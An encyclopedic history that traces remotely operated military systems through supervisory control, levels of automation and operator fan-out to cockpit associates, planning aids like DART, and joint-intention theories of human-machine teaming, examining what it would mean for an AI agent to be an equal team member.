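# From remotely operated military systems to human-machine teams: the history, and the dispute over AI agents as equals

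## From remote control to supervision, and what an equal team member would be

A remotely operated military system is a vehicle or weapon that a person controls from a distance by wire, radio or satellite. Armed forces have used such systems since the nineteenth century, mostly to send explosives or cameras where they did not want to send people. For a long time the machine moved only when somebody moved a control. Later, engineers added computers that could run part of the job while a person watched. Researchers then began to write about software that would fill a role in a crew or a staff. This arrangement is now usually called a human-machine team, meaning people and synthetic agents working on a shared task and depending on each other to do it. A synthetic agent is any software that fills a role in a team, and an AI agent is a synthetic agent that runs on a language model. Many authors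 write "human-autonomy team" or "human-AI team" for the same thing.

Some writers go further and call the machine an equal collaborator, or a peer. This has more often been a research idea and a slogan than a formal status, and people use "equal" to make several largely unrelated claims. The history helps to distinguish these claims, because engineers took most of the steps away from direct control for practical reasons rather than to make machines equal to people.

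### Steering from a distance

Several inventors, including John Louis Lay and John Ericsson, built remotely steered torpedoes in the early 1870s, and in 1877 Louis Brennan patented the first practical wire-guided one. A winch on the shore pulled two wires off drums inside the Brennan torpedo. The turning drums drove its propellers, and the operator steered by pulling one wire faster than the other. In 1898 Nikola Tesla demonstrated a boat that he steered by radio instead of by wire. He tried to sell the system to the United States military, which turned him down.

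Both inventions are examples of teleoperation, the direct, continuous control of a machine by a person at a distance. By the Second World War, it was being used in land combat. Soviet teletanks were light tanks without crews, controlled by radio from a second tank hundreds of metres behind. The German Goliath was a knee-high tracked demolition charge that a soldier steered with a joystick through a trailing cable, which an enemy could cut if they reached it. In 1944 the Americans packed old bombers with explosives and steered them by radio from another aircraft, but a human crew had to take off in each bomber and then bail out.

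The V-1 flying bomb of the same year, by contrast, flew a preset course with nobody steering, as did the American Hewitt-Sperry Automatic Airplane, which first flew in 1917. Neither chose anything along the way. So a machine can be uncrewed without being remotely controlled, and neither property makes it a decision-maker.

Remotely controlled drones could already be highly manoeuvrable by the early 1970s. In May 1971, off California, the US Navy set a remotely flown Firebee drone against two F-4 Phantom fighters with experienced pilots. The drone could pull six g within three seconds of receiving the command, and every missile the Phantoms fired at it missed. Later that year the Air Force began launching missiles and glide bombs from Firebees at mock air-defence sites. The tests went well, but nobody senior took up the idea, and the service disbanded the test squadron in 1979.

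The camera made drones commonplace. Israel developed light reconnaissance drones in the late 1970s and the 1980s, the United States bought and copied them, and in the 1990s the American Predator added a satellite link that let its crew sit on another continent. The first killing by an American drone took place in Kandahar on 7 October 2001. A Predator's pilot flies the aircraft from a ground station while a sensor operator points the camera and the targeting laser, usually with an intelligence specialist alongside. The aircraft holds its altitude and follows its route, but people make all the decisions. Researchers later often used a simulated three-person drone crew to test synthetic teammates.

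Most military robots are still teleoperated. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy claimed that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months.

### What strains the link

Delay is the oldest complaint about remote control. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres up. The aircraft's picture travels up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command returns the same way, a total of about 144,000 kilometres. At the speed of light that takes about half a second, and the equipment adds more. That delay is tolerable when turning a camera but dangerous when landing an aeroplane, so Predator units kept a separate crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, for take-off and landing. With longer delays, operators tend to make a small movement, wait to see what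 it did, then make another.

Bandwidth, the amount of data that the link can carry per second, limits what the operator sees. A modest black-and-white picture of 128 by 128 dots, with 4 bits of grey per dot and 28 frames a second, needs about 1.8 million bits per second. Early experiments on remote manipulation, with only two subjects, found that a well-trained operator could do familiar tasks with about 50,000 bits per second. That is too little to send even one full-quality frame a second, so the system has to reduce the frame rate, the resolution or the number of grey shades. Because the finding covers familiar tasks, it leaves open how well an operator would manage with a poor picture of something unexpected.

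An enemy can also jam the radio link, which cuts off both the operator's view and control of the vehicle. A 2023 estimate put Ukraine's losses at 10,000 drones a month, and jamming accounted for many of them. One response has been to return to control by wire, with drones that unspool optical fibre behind them as they fly. Another is to build vehicles that can continue without their operators. Designers of armed drones already had this in mind in the late 1990s. They intended the aircraft to handle the details of flight under an operator's supervision, and to continue the mission if the link failed.

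The last strain is the number of people needed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, described the hope that one operator would control many vehicles, but noted that at the time it took many operators to control one. Teleoperation removes people from danger but still requires roughly as many of them.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), pointed out that a slow link resembles an inattentive operator. In both cases, the vehicle receives no useful command for some time. Techniques that engineers had developed for slow links, such as giving the robot a list of points to pass through, therefore also suit an operator who is busy with something else. Jamming causes the same kind of gap, but of unknown length. To survive any of these gaps, a machine needs something to do until commands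 resume.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes when needed, while the machine runs its own control loop. Much of the early work concerned the sea floor, where divers were reaching their limits and murky water and poor communication channels made direct remote control clumsy. The engineers considered a fully independent robot but concluded that nobody knew how to build one. Instead, they added a modest computer to the remotely operated arm and left the planning and decisions to the person.

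SUPERMAN, a system that came out of MIT in the late 1970s, shows what that meant in practice. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator moves it to the nut by hand control, presses a button to record the position, and enters a short list of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull back slightly. The program then tests for resistance. If the arm meets more than a set amount, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, returns to the start and turns again. If it meets less, the nut is free and the program ends. The operator presses one button and watches the arm repeat the cycle until the nut is free. The operator can take over by grabbing the control stick or pressing "stop".

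The person in this example plans the task, orders the arm to do it, monitors the work and occasionally intervenes. The arm runs a small control loop on its own, deciding only whether to turn the nut again, so the operator can look away between checks.

How much discretion to hand over was the question behind the best-known tool of the period. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. Level 1 leaves the whole job to the person. Four of the higher ones give the flavour:

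- At level 3 the computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
- At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level 6 the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
- At level 10 the computer does the whole job if it judges that the job should be done, and tells the person only if it judges that the person should know.

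The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for weapons. If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system goes ahead with the action, so an operator who is distracted, asleep or cut off by jamming has in effect consented. Military writers often mark the same boundary by describing the person as "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6.

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The book adds that critics faulted their scale for offering designers no guidance, though that was never its purpose. A more serious weakness is that a single number can describe only one function. A planning tool may collect weather reports without telling anyone (about level 8) but only suggest a route (level 3), and averaging the two levels would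 be meaningless. The scale also has only one dimension, so it treats more automation as less human control, even though both can increase together. A modern camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself and leaves the photographer with more control over the picture.

Researchers saw early that supervision creates its own problems. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, explained why such jobs go wrong. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the hard tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also take over when conditions become abnormal, after hours or weeks without practice.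 Any proposal to keep a machine safe by having a person watch it has to address these problems, whether it concerns planning software or a chemical plant.

### How many vehicles can one person handle?

Supervisory control promised to turn the ratio of people to vehicles around, and that promise has a formula. Olsen and Goodrich started from neglect time, the period for which a robot can do without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The number of vehicles that one person can handle is the fan-out:

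fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Take a drone that runs unattended for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of its operator's time. While it runs, the operator can serve four other drones for a minute each, which makes five drones in total. The "+ 1" is the drone that the operator is dealing with at the moment.

In pure teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero and fan-out falls to one, its minimum. The formula therefore cannot describe a Predator, which needs several people at once because flying, watching and interpreting happen in parallel. Fan-out applies only after designers have reduced the work to tasks that one person can do one at a time.

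Five is also too high, because several vehicles can need the operator at once, and some then have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 1 minute on average, the operator can handle 4 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3 drones instead of five.

Some of that waiting happens because two vehicles need attention and the operator can solve only one complex problem at a time. A vehicle also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting in a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones' targets and routes were planned before take-off. The operator replanned when something unexpected came up, and gave the commands to arm and to fire, which the software accepted only when preset rules of engagement allowed. When the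 calculation included the waits, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the largest cause. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated mode, in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as an upper limit and warned against reading it as a forecast for any particular operator.

A further problem is that neglect time, which is meant to describe the robot, partly describes its user. Olsen and Goodrich had seen in their experiments that users often stepped in before the robot needed them, sometimes for good reason (the robot was heading into a dead end) and sometimes because they did not trust it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits how many robots one operator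 can handle, and the wider the gap between that ability and the operator's estimate, the further the number actually handled falls below the limit. In their study, the two most common older formulas both overestimated this number.

The arithmetic gives builders a reason to want machines that can go longer without attention and operators who judge those machines correctly. The need is greatest when the supervisor already has a full-time job, as a fighter pilot would when leading collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed ones. None of this requires a machine to be anything like a peer, and Olsen and Goodrich wrote that they were "interested in effective servants."

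### Automation and autonomy

Discussions of machines as teammates usually begin by distinguishing automation from autonomy. Automation is technology that carries out a specified function under human supervision. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions within a set domain, including in situations nobody scripted.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who trusts an autopilot with her life and thinks of it as part of the controls. She would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of her human wingman. Both machines make sophisticated decisions that her survival depends on. But the autopilot does one predictable thing that she can check, while she has to believe that the drone will help her when she needs it, in circumstances that neither she nor its designers foresaw.

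It is a good example, though the distinction is less firm than it looks. Lyons and colleagues write that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the distinction depends on the human observer. They also quote a definition of autonomy as technology that can work with people as a teammate. Anyone who adopts that definition has assumed from the start that an autonomous machine can be a teammate.

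The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the body that advises the US government on science, more usefully divides autonomy into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, however clever the soldier is. A spacecraft that shuts itself down on detecting a fault has high autonomy for protecting itself, though on the stricter definition above it is merely automated, since engineers scripted its response. This disagreement over wording matters to anyone reading a press release, because a claim that a system "is autonomous" may mean that it can handle situations nobody foresaw, or only that it acts without a person triggering it.

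People's attachment to a machine is not evidence that it is autonomous. American soldiers have named their robots and held funerals for destroyed ones, and in a survey of 746 people in the military, 80 per cent said they liked or loved theirs. Yet most such robots are remotely operated and make no choices of their own. Lyons and colleagues give the converse example of an automated warehouse cart, which plans its own work and steers around people but has no social relation to them.

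### Three roles in a team

In a 2004 chapter, Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh distinguished three roles for a machine agent in a team. It can support one person in their own task, support the team as a whole, or serve as an equal member. Later authors repeat this classification more often than any other.

An agent that supports one person works like a familiar decision aid, and that person remains in charge of the subtask. An agent that supports the whole team isn't assigned to any one member. It might pass a report to whoever needs it, or notice that two members are working from different maps. *Agent Roles in Human Teams* (Lewis, Sycara and Payne, 2003) describes a series of experiments on agents that aided human teams, in which modest, largely clerical services such as relaying and reminding seemed particularly effective, though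 this result reflects the software of the time.

The equal team member is the role that matters most for the dispute. Early descriptions called the agent only "more or less" equal, and they included three different arrangements under this role. The agent might do the tasks that a human teammate would do, do a person's task in parallel in order to criticise the result, or do a person's task while somebody monitors it. The critic gives a second opinion but decides nothing, and the monitored agent is back under supervisory control. Only the agent that takes a human teammate's place looks like a colleague, and even then its standing depends on what that role includes.

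Definitions of a human-AI team do not help much in establishing what an equal member would be. One that the National Academies cite requires only that at least one person and at least one AI system have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, without specifying their rank.

### What a planning staff does

Many of the later claims about machine peers concern mission planning, the work of turning an assigned mission into a plan. In the sequence the US Army teaches, a headquarters first receives the mission from above. The staff works out what the higher commander wants to achieve, which forces and how much time are available, and what is still unknown about the enemy. Staff officers then develop several candidate plans, called courses of action, and play each one through against the enemy's likely reactions. They compare the results and recommend one. The commander chooses, and the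 staff writes the orders that subordinate units will carry out. *Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams*, an early paper in this research, used joint operation planning as its example of a task for which no one person or service has all the expertise and information. Such planning therefore takes a team, and software that moves information around has an obvious place in it.

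All three of Sycara and Lewis's roles fit into such a staff. A program could support one person by calculating fuel needs for the logistics officer, or support the team by notifying every section when the time of attack changes. An equal member would fill a staff position. It would, for example, produce the estimate of what the enemy will do, and the other officers would build on that estimate as they would on a human colleague's. Such an agent could take part in every step except choosing a course of action, because that decision does not belong to the staff, human or otherwise.

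### Equal in what?

The planning staff shows why "equal" needs a complement. There are at least four things in which a machine might equal its human colleagues.

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own initiative towards a goal. An officer with agency notices that the bridge on the chosen route cannot carry tanks, and says so without being asked. Capability is being able to do the work as well as the rest of the team. Authority is the right to decide and to have others act on the decision. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome to a superior, an inquiry or a court.

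People in human teams often have capability, agency, authority or responsibility without having all four. A sergeant may judge the terrain better than the lieutenant who commands him. A staff officer may have great capability and agency but no authority to order a company to move. A commander is responsible for a plan that other people wrote. With machines, the four are separated even further. The Firebee outflew two Phantoms in 1971, but all the initiative came from its operator on the ground. The ground-collision system in the F-16 takes the controls from a pilot who is about to fly into a hillside, recovers the aircraft and hands it back. It holds real but narrow authority for a few seconds, yet nobody would call it responsible for the sortie.

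Evidence for one kind of equality is therefore not evidence for another. A test in which software writes plans as good as an officer's is evidence about capability. It doesn't show whether the software would have noticed that the plan needed changing, and it is irrelevant to who should sign the order.

Some of the strongest advocates of teaming claim none of the four. Xu and Gao (2024), two specialists in human-centred design, defend the teammate idea in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*. They hold that teaming does not necessarily imply equivalence in agency, capability, responsibility or authority, even among humans. They draw this point from the National Academies report, and they want humans to lead the team and keep ultimate authority. The National Academies committee found significant value in treating people and AI as a team, because doing so directs attention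 to how the members communicate and coordinate. It also held that the human should in general have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. The words "in general" allow for cases such as the collision system, but not for a machine with an equal vote on the plan.

Tsamados et al. (2024), who draw their examples from defence and security, argue that control is better understood as the product of collaborative agency among several agents than as exclusive human supervision. Bainbridge's bored operator gives this argument some support, since a person who only watches may control very little. But the argument is about how control comes about, and so mostly about agency. A commander could accept all of it, work with software that takes the initiative and objects to bad plans, and still be the only one who can approve a course of action.

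## Cockpit associates and planning aids, 1983 to 2000

The first large military attempt to build software that would work with a crew came out of DARPA's research plan *Strategic Computing* (October 1983). DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds speculative research for the US armed forces. According to Fikes and Garvey's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to machine intelligence and named three uses for it: an associate for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy.

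DARPA included the three applications partly to win over Congress. According to the Good Science Project's history of the programme, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund broad research and let applications follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought politicians would pay only for something they could picture. DARPA also wanted the applications to require more than existing technology could deliver, so that researchers would have concrete goals. The Pilot's Associate therefore depended from the start on faster computers and better speech recognition that other teams had yet to build.

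Early descriptions called the Pilot's Associate a "virtual crew member". Some people compared it to R2-D2, the robot that rides behind the pilot in *Star Wars*, though others in the military objected. Neither description settled which jobs the software would do. *Pilot's Associate* (1985), a paper subtitled "What Should it Do?", proposed starting with everything the aircraft and crew together must accomplish, working out the decisions and actions this requires, and then choosing which to assign to the computer.

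Preliminary studies concluded that five expert systems could share the work. An expert system is a program built from if-then rules that engineers collect from human specialists. Development began in February 1986 with two teams working independently. DARPA gave McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for a version to help with ground attack, and Lockheed $13.2 million for one to help with air combat. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they expected the experience to help them bid for the Air Force's next fighter.

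### Two assessors, two planners and an interface

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991), written by the Air Force's programme manager and chief engineer, describes a design with five subsystems. Situation assessment worked out what was happening outside the aircraft, and system status assessed the aircraft itself. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, and the mission planner dealt with their effects on the plan the pilot had been briefed on before take-off. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the other four subsystems to the pilot.

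In McDonnell's version, the subsystems communicated through a "blackboard", an area of shared memory. When one subsystem posted a result there, such as a new missile site, any other subsystem with a rule about missile sites could react. This meant programmers did not have to write separate communication code for each pair of subsystems.

Lizza, Banks and Whelan described a simulated mission using this version in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO research conference. In the demonstration, planned for February 1989, an aircraft modelled on the F-15 flies towards a column of tanks at 200 feet and 450 knots. Soon after it crosses the front line, the search radar of an unknown missile site comes on.

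Situation assessment first estimates from the sensor data whether the radar is still searching or already tracking the aircraft, how soon the aircraft will come within range, and the earliest the site could fire. A spatial database then flags any segment of the planned route that crosses the area the site threatens.

The tactics planner chooses between two responses, largely according to how far away the site is. If the site is far enough away, the tactics planner selects a long-term "avoid" response, and the mission planner reworks the approach, attack and exit as necessary. If the site is close, the tactics planner selects a short-term "evade" response, which changes only the threatened segments.

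The software finds the new route by searching a "danger map", a grid that rates how exposed an aircraft flying at 200 feet would be at each point. It uses A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of the penalty so far and the estimated penalty still to come. A coarse search picks the waypoints and a finer one joins them. Another routine then adjusts fuel and speed so that the aircraft still reaches the target at the planned time.

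In the demonstration, the first site is far enough away to avoid. A second site appears just after the pilot has fired at the tanks, when the aircraft is already inside its lethal radius, and the software plans a quick escape route. A large map shows the pilot the terrain and each site's range and line of sight, with a warning when the most dangerous site can shoot. The software sets up the sensors and displays automatically, selecting, for example, a radar map at long range and an infrared picture at short range.

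### What the demonstrations showed

McDonnell's first attempt at such a mission, in June 1988, had gone badly. One minute of simulated flight took about two hours to compute, and only one of the six planned mission segments ran on fully integrated software. The team had designed for a future massively parallel computer and had broken the expert knowledge into small rules that could each take only one action. It then had to imitate that computer on seven ordinary machines, which exchanged updates after every step of the simulation.

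The team rebuilt much of the software in five months, using larger rules and subsystems that no longer waited for each other, and the 1989 version ran in real time. But the team's managers played down the result. The software had computed the danger map before the simulation started, which took several minutes, and the system-status assessor monitored little besides fuel. The managers called the system a "functional skeleton" and said they could credibly claim only that its speed had improved impressively.

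A third demonstration, scheduled for October 1990, updated the danger map during the flight. It also introduced a "task network", a hierarchical model of the pilot's and the software's current tasks and the assumptions behind each one. If an event broke one of those assumptions, the software tried to handle the problem within that task, and passed it up the hierarchy if it could not. The design included components to estimate what the pilot was aware of and to catch the pilot's errors, but the team did not build them for the demonstration.

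Lockheed's version had an early success in March 1988, when it dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulated cockpit, made a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Thirty minutes of flight took 180 minutes to compute, which was roughly on schedule because the plan counted on faster computers arriving around 1990. The system's five expert systems had each worked alone, but when the team joined them together they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective. Lockheed then added a "plan and goal graph", a shared representation that helped the software infer what the pilot wanted and advise accordingly. Theorists of teamwork soon gave formal accounts of the same problem of how team members come to share an intention.

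The Air Force hoped to have the system in aircraft within three years of the 1988 demonstration, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. According to the Good Science Project, the software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would leave the aircraft relative to each other, which is much of what a fighter pilot needs to know.

Banks and Lizza listed the areas in which research had not kept up with the design: reasoning with uncertain information, modelling the pilot, and the tools for building such systems. Methods of verifying and validating the software were also lacking, and this was "quickly becoming a program issue". They counted finding these gaps as part of the programme's purpose. That standard is generous, since any project designed to need technology that does not exist can meet it. But the list is specific, and two of the items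 directly affect whether software can be a crew member. Software with a poor model of the pilot will often misjudge what the pilot is trying to do, and an air force has little basis for giving software authority if nobody can verify how it will behave.

The Pilot's Associate programme had a rule that "the pilot is in charge". When a French delegate at the NATO conference asked about the pilot's creativity, the presenter replied that the software must not obstruct it, and that if the software lost track of the situation, it should stay quiet until it caught up. A Dutch delegate asked whether the pilot and the software, as two intelligent systems, might monitor each other, with the software warning the pilot of flawed reasoning. The reply was that a foundation for this existed, but the whole area was very "pilot-sensitive". Early descriptions of an equal team member included criticising a person's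 decisions, so the Pilot's Associate fell short of equality where pilots were likely to object, as well as where the technology was weak.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Army took up the idea in the 1990s with a five-year, $80 million contract for an associate in a future two-person attack and scout helicopter. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, described the Cockpit Information Manager, the part the crew would notice most.

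By then, Miller explained, "associate" meant a system that can do roughly the same range of activities as a human expert. It takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows a human colleague's lead, and it coordinates its work across everything going on. Traditional automation, which would include an autopilot, serves a single function regardless of what the operator is trying to achieve. The helicopter's advanced sensors and targeting equipment belonged to this class, for which Miller borrowed another author's term, "assistant or slave systems".

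So "associate" implied more breadth and initiative than "autopilot", but it implied less than "colleague", which in this definition means the human, who leads. Miller was writing sixteen years after DARPA's plan, however, so the definition may not be the reason DARPA chose the name. People in the field also didn't always keep to this modest meaning. *The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Cockpit Information Manager*, a paper by Miller, Hannen and Guerlain, calls the system "a New Crew Member" in its subtitle.

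The manager relied on crew intent estimation, inferring from the crew's actions what they were trying to do. Before take-off, engineers built a task network for the mission, with conditions that marked each task as started or finished. For example, if the sensors detected an unexpected enemy, the software activated a task called "actions on contact". Because sensors could miss things, and none at the time could detect rifle fire, the software also compared the pilots' behaviour with stored templates. If a pilot began to fly evasively, swing the weapons round and talk on the radio, it could infer that the crew had met an enemy even though no sensor had detected one. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* describes a parallel project in which detecting the pilot's intent was also a central function.

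Each active task had a ranked list of the information it required, and the manager used these lists to arrange the cockpit displays. A crew flying towards its target would see a wide map with routes and navigation points. On contact with an enemy, the map would zoom in, threat symbols would replace the navigation symbols, and any pop-up window would move to where it hid nothing important. If the crew decided to attack, a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page.

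The software scored each possible arrangement on how well it met these needs, how much work it left the crew and how far it departed from what the pilots expected to see. If time allowed, it tried other arrangements and used the best one. It chose only among familiar displays, because pilots train on fixed conventions and have no time to study an unfamiliar screen under fire.

The manager could also divide up tasks, but only in ways that the pilots had approved before the flight. For a report on an enemy sighting, they might allow three options: the copilot writes it, the software writes it and the copilot approves it, or the software writes and sends it on its own. They could also mark one option as strongly preferred. During the flight, the software chose among the approved options, weighing any such preference against the crew's workload.

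Four small lighted buttons on each instrument panel showed, in words, the software's current estimate of the mission phase and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. Earlier associates had not given crews such a direct view of the software's estimate of their intentions. Pilots could correct the manager by pressing a button to override an estimate and enter a new one. They could also switch off any of the manager's functions at any time through a settings page called TAILOR.

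This gave the crew the final say over the displays, but only after the manager had changed them. The manager was past level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it acted without waiting for approval and left the pilots to object. Miller accepted this trade-off, writing that operators might sometimes have to give up some autonomy for faster reactions.

### What the pilots reported

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They received an average of 10.8 hours of simulator training and 13.9 hours of classroom training. Each crew flew 14 shorter scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. The enemies were simulated, and people played the wingmen and the operations centre. The crews had the whole associate for half of the flights, and for the other half had the same advanced sensors and targeting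 equipment without the software that tied them together.

After each full mission, the pilots rated their workload on TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. The average was 57 points without the associate and 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. On separate questions about particular mission tasks, however, they rated themselves more effective with the associate, by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

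Pilots gave intent estimation mixed ratings. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they gave 4.15 for how often the software recognised contact with an enemy when it should have. They gave 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it did so wrongly, when they meant to carry on past the threat. Miller listed better discrimination during deliberate attacks among the needed improvements. The software's templates presumably could not easily distinguish a crew flying towards an enemy on purpose from one that had just been surprised by an enemy.

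On average, pilots overrode or corrected the displays between "seldom" and "now and then". They found the manager almost always predictable, and they rated the four intent buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. Three of the four display functions met the usefulness score the team had set beforehand. Miller suggested that the predictability and the buttons may have made pilots willing to tolerate the errors. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because no crew flew with the manager but without the buttons.

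There are stronger reasons for caution. Miller's results are the opinions of eight people, and the developers published them before the objective performance data had been analyzed. The trial compared the whole associate with no associate, so it does not show how much of the lower workload came from the Cockpit Information Manager. The trial version could estimate intent for only one task, contact with an enemy, and it did not allocate tasks, because the team had run short of time and money. All eight pilots left every function switched on during the full missions, which Miller took as a sign of trust, but leaving them on also required no effort.

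The trial therefore supports the narrow claim that pilots could work with software that inferred their intentions, sometimes wrongly, provided that its inferences changed only the display. The Army still did not know how pilots would respond if the same software took over part of their job.

### Planning aids that people used

Planning software from the same period faced fewer technical obstacles, because a headquarters has room for large computers and doesn't need an answer within seconds. In 1985 developers working on the Navy's part of Strategic Computing installed computers in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. The computers received the same live data as the headquarters but were isolated so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Navy officers tried each prototype there and told the developers what to change. The Good Science Project reports that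 by 1987 the system did in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken 15 hours, and that one of its expert systems was soon helping to monitor ships in the Pacific.

The best-known planning aid of the period is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. It came out of a later planning programme that DARPA ran with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, and US Transportation Command used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. A transport plan for a deployment specifies which people and equipment have to travel, from where and by when. Planners have to check that the plan is feasible, for instance that there are enough ships and aircraft to carry everything in time. DART combined expert analysis routines with database software to do this check, and reduced the time needed for a feasibility estimate from four days to hours.

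People wrote the transport plans, DART checked whether they would work, and people decided what to do about the results. The faster checks still mattered, because a staff that gets results the same day can revise a plan several times in the time one check used to take.

Fikes and Garvey call DART the first major operational military use of AI. The Navy was using an expert system at Pearl Harbor earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as major. Their figure for the time saved comes from DARPA, which paid for the work, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from better data handling.

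The same programme also developed software that generates plans. A common method was the hierarchical task network, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions someone can carry out directly. "Move the battalion" might become loading, flying and unloading, each with its own steps. Experts supply the templates for these breakdowns, which makes the search much faster because the program does not have to discover a strategy. But the program can use only strategies that somebody has written down, a limit that planners built on language models would later loosen.

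The programme could not automate some problems, so it built tools that helped people write plans themselves. The Air Campaign Planning Tool led officers through the steps of a plan, linked each step to an objective and flagged what was missing. The Air Force used it in large exercises in Korea and Europe, and to plan flights enforcing no-fly zones after the Gulf War.

### Mixed-initiative planning

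Mixed-initiative planning falls between software that checks a plan and software that writes one. A person and a program take turns proposing and revising, with the program searching large numbers of possibilities and the person making the broader judgements. Fikes and Garvey justify this approach by arguing that real planning problems were too complex to automate fully and that, even where full automation was possible, people might not trust a plan they had not seen develop or helped to shape.

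Their main example is the Barrel Allocator, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that the Air Force's Air Mobility Command used to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. The command usually had more missions than it could serve, so no schedule could meet every requirement. An automatic scheduler would leave some missions out.

In a hypothetical exchange, a planner enters ten missions for a day when eight aircraft are free. The program schedules eight and shows that the other two cannot go without breaking a constraint. The planner knows from a phone call that one of the two remaining cargoes, a load of tents, can arrive a day late, and relaxes its delivery date. The program searches again and schedules the tents for the following day. The planner then tries another change, such as moving a different mission's departure time, to see whether the tenth will fit, and compares the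 results before choosing a schedule.

The program in this example does nearly all of the computing, but the planner supplies the decisive fact, which was in no database. The planner also holds the most important authority, which is to decide which constraints can be relaxed. A program could relax a delivery date just as easily, but it could not determine whether the receiving unit could do without its tents. The Barrel Allocator's level of automation was adjustable, so it could do more or less before prompting the user. Trying out changes also gave users a better idea of what the program could do, and Fikes and Garvey credit this with increasing users' trust in its decisions.

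In 1996 DARPA began a more ambitious programme for the staff that directs a whole air campaign. It aimed to cut the time needed to respond to a new mission requirement from days to hours or even minutes. Demonstrations suggested this was feasible, but adopting the software would have meant modifying or replacing existing systems, and the cost and risk kept most of it out of use. The parts that reached the Air Force were improved versions of the Barrel Allocator and the Air Campaign Planning Tool, which planners already knew how to use.

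## What a machine must do to count as a team member: theories of 1991 to 2007

Lockheed designed its plan and goal graph to remedy conflicting advice in one cockpit. Other researchers wanted a general theory of what each member, whether a person or a program, must believe and intend for a group to be a team.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, used driving to show how a team differs from a group that only coordinates. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate by signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team. When drivers decide to travel somewhere as a convoy, the group behaves more like a single agent, with beliefs, goals and intentions beyond those of each driver.

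### Joint intentions

A driver in ordinary traffic who finds the road closed can turn round without telling anyone, but a convoy driver who did so would let the others down, even if turning round was the right decision. The theory of joint intentions makes this difference precise. Levesque et al. (1990) had already defined joint commitment formally in *On Acting Together* and used the definition to predict what team members will often need to tell each other.

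The definition depends on mutual belief. A team mutually believes something when every member believes it, every member believes that the others believe it, and so on. For a program, "believing" something only means storing it as data that its rules can use.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, presents the definition in a form that engineers could work from. Let p be the team's goal, such as delivering ammunition to a depot, and let q be the reason for it, such as the troops there needing ammunition. The members are jointly committed to p when three conditions hold:

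1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each of them holds p as a "weak goal", and will do so until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. (It is irrelevant if q is false.)

A member can hold a weak goal in two ways. Usually the member believes p is still false and wants it to be true. Otherwise, the member has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and is committed to making the whole team aware of this.

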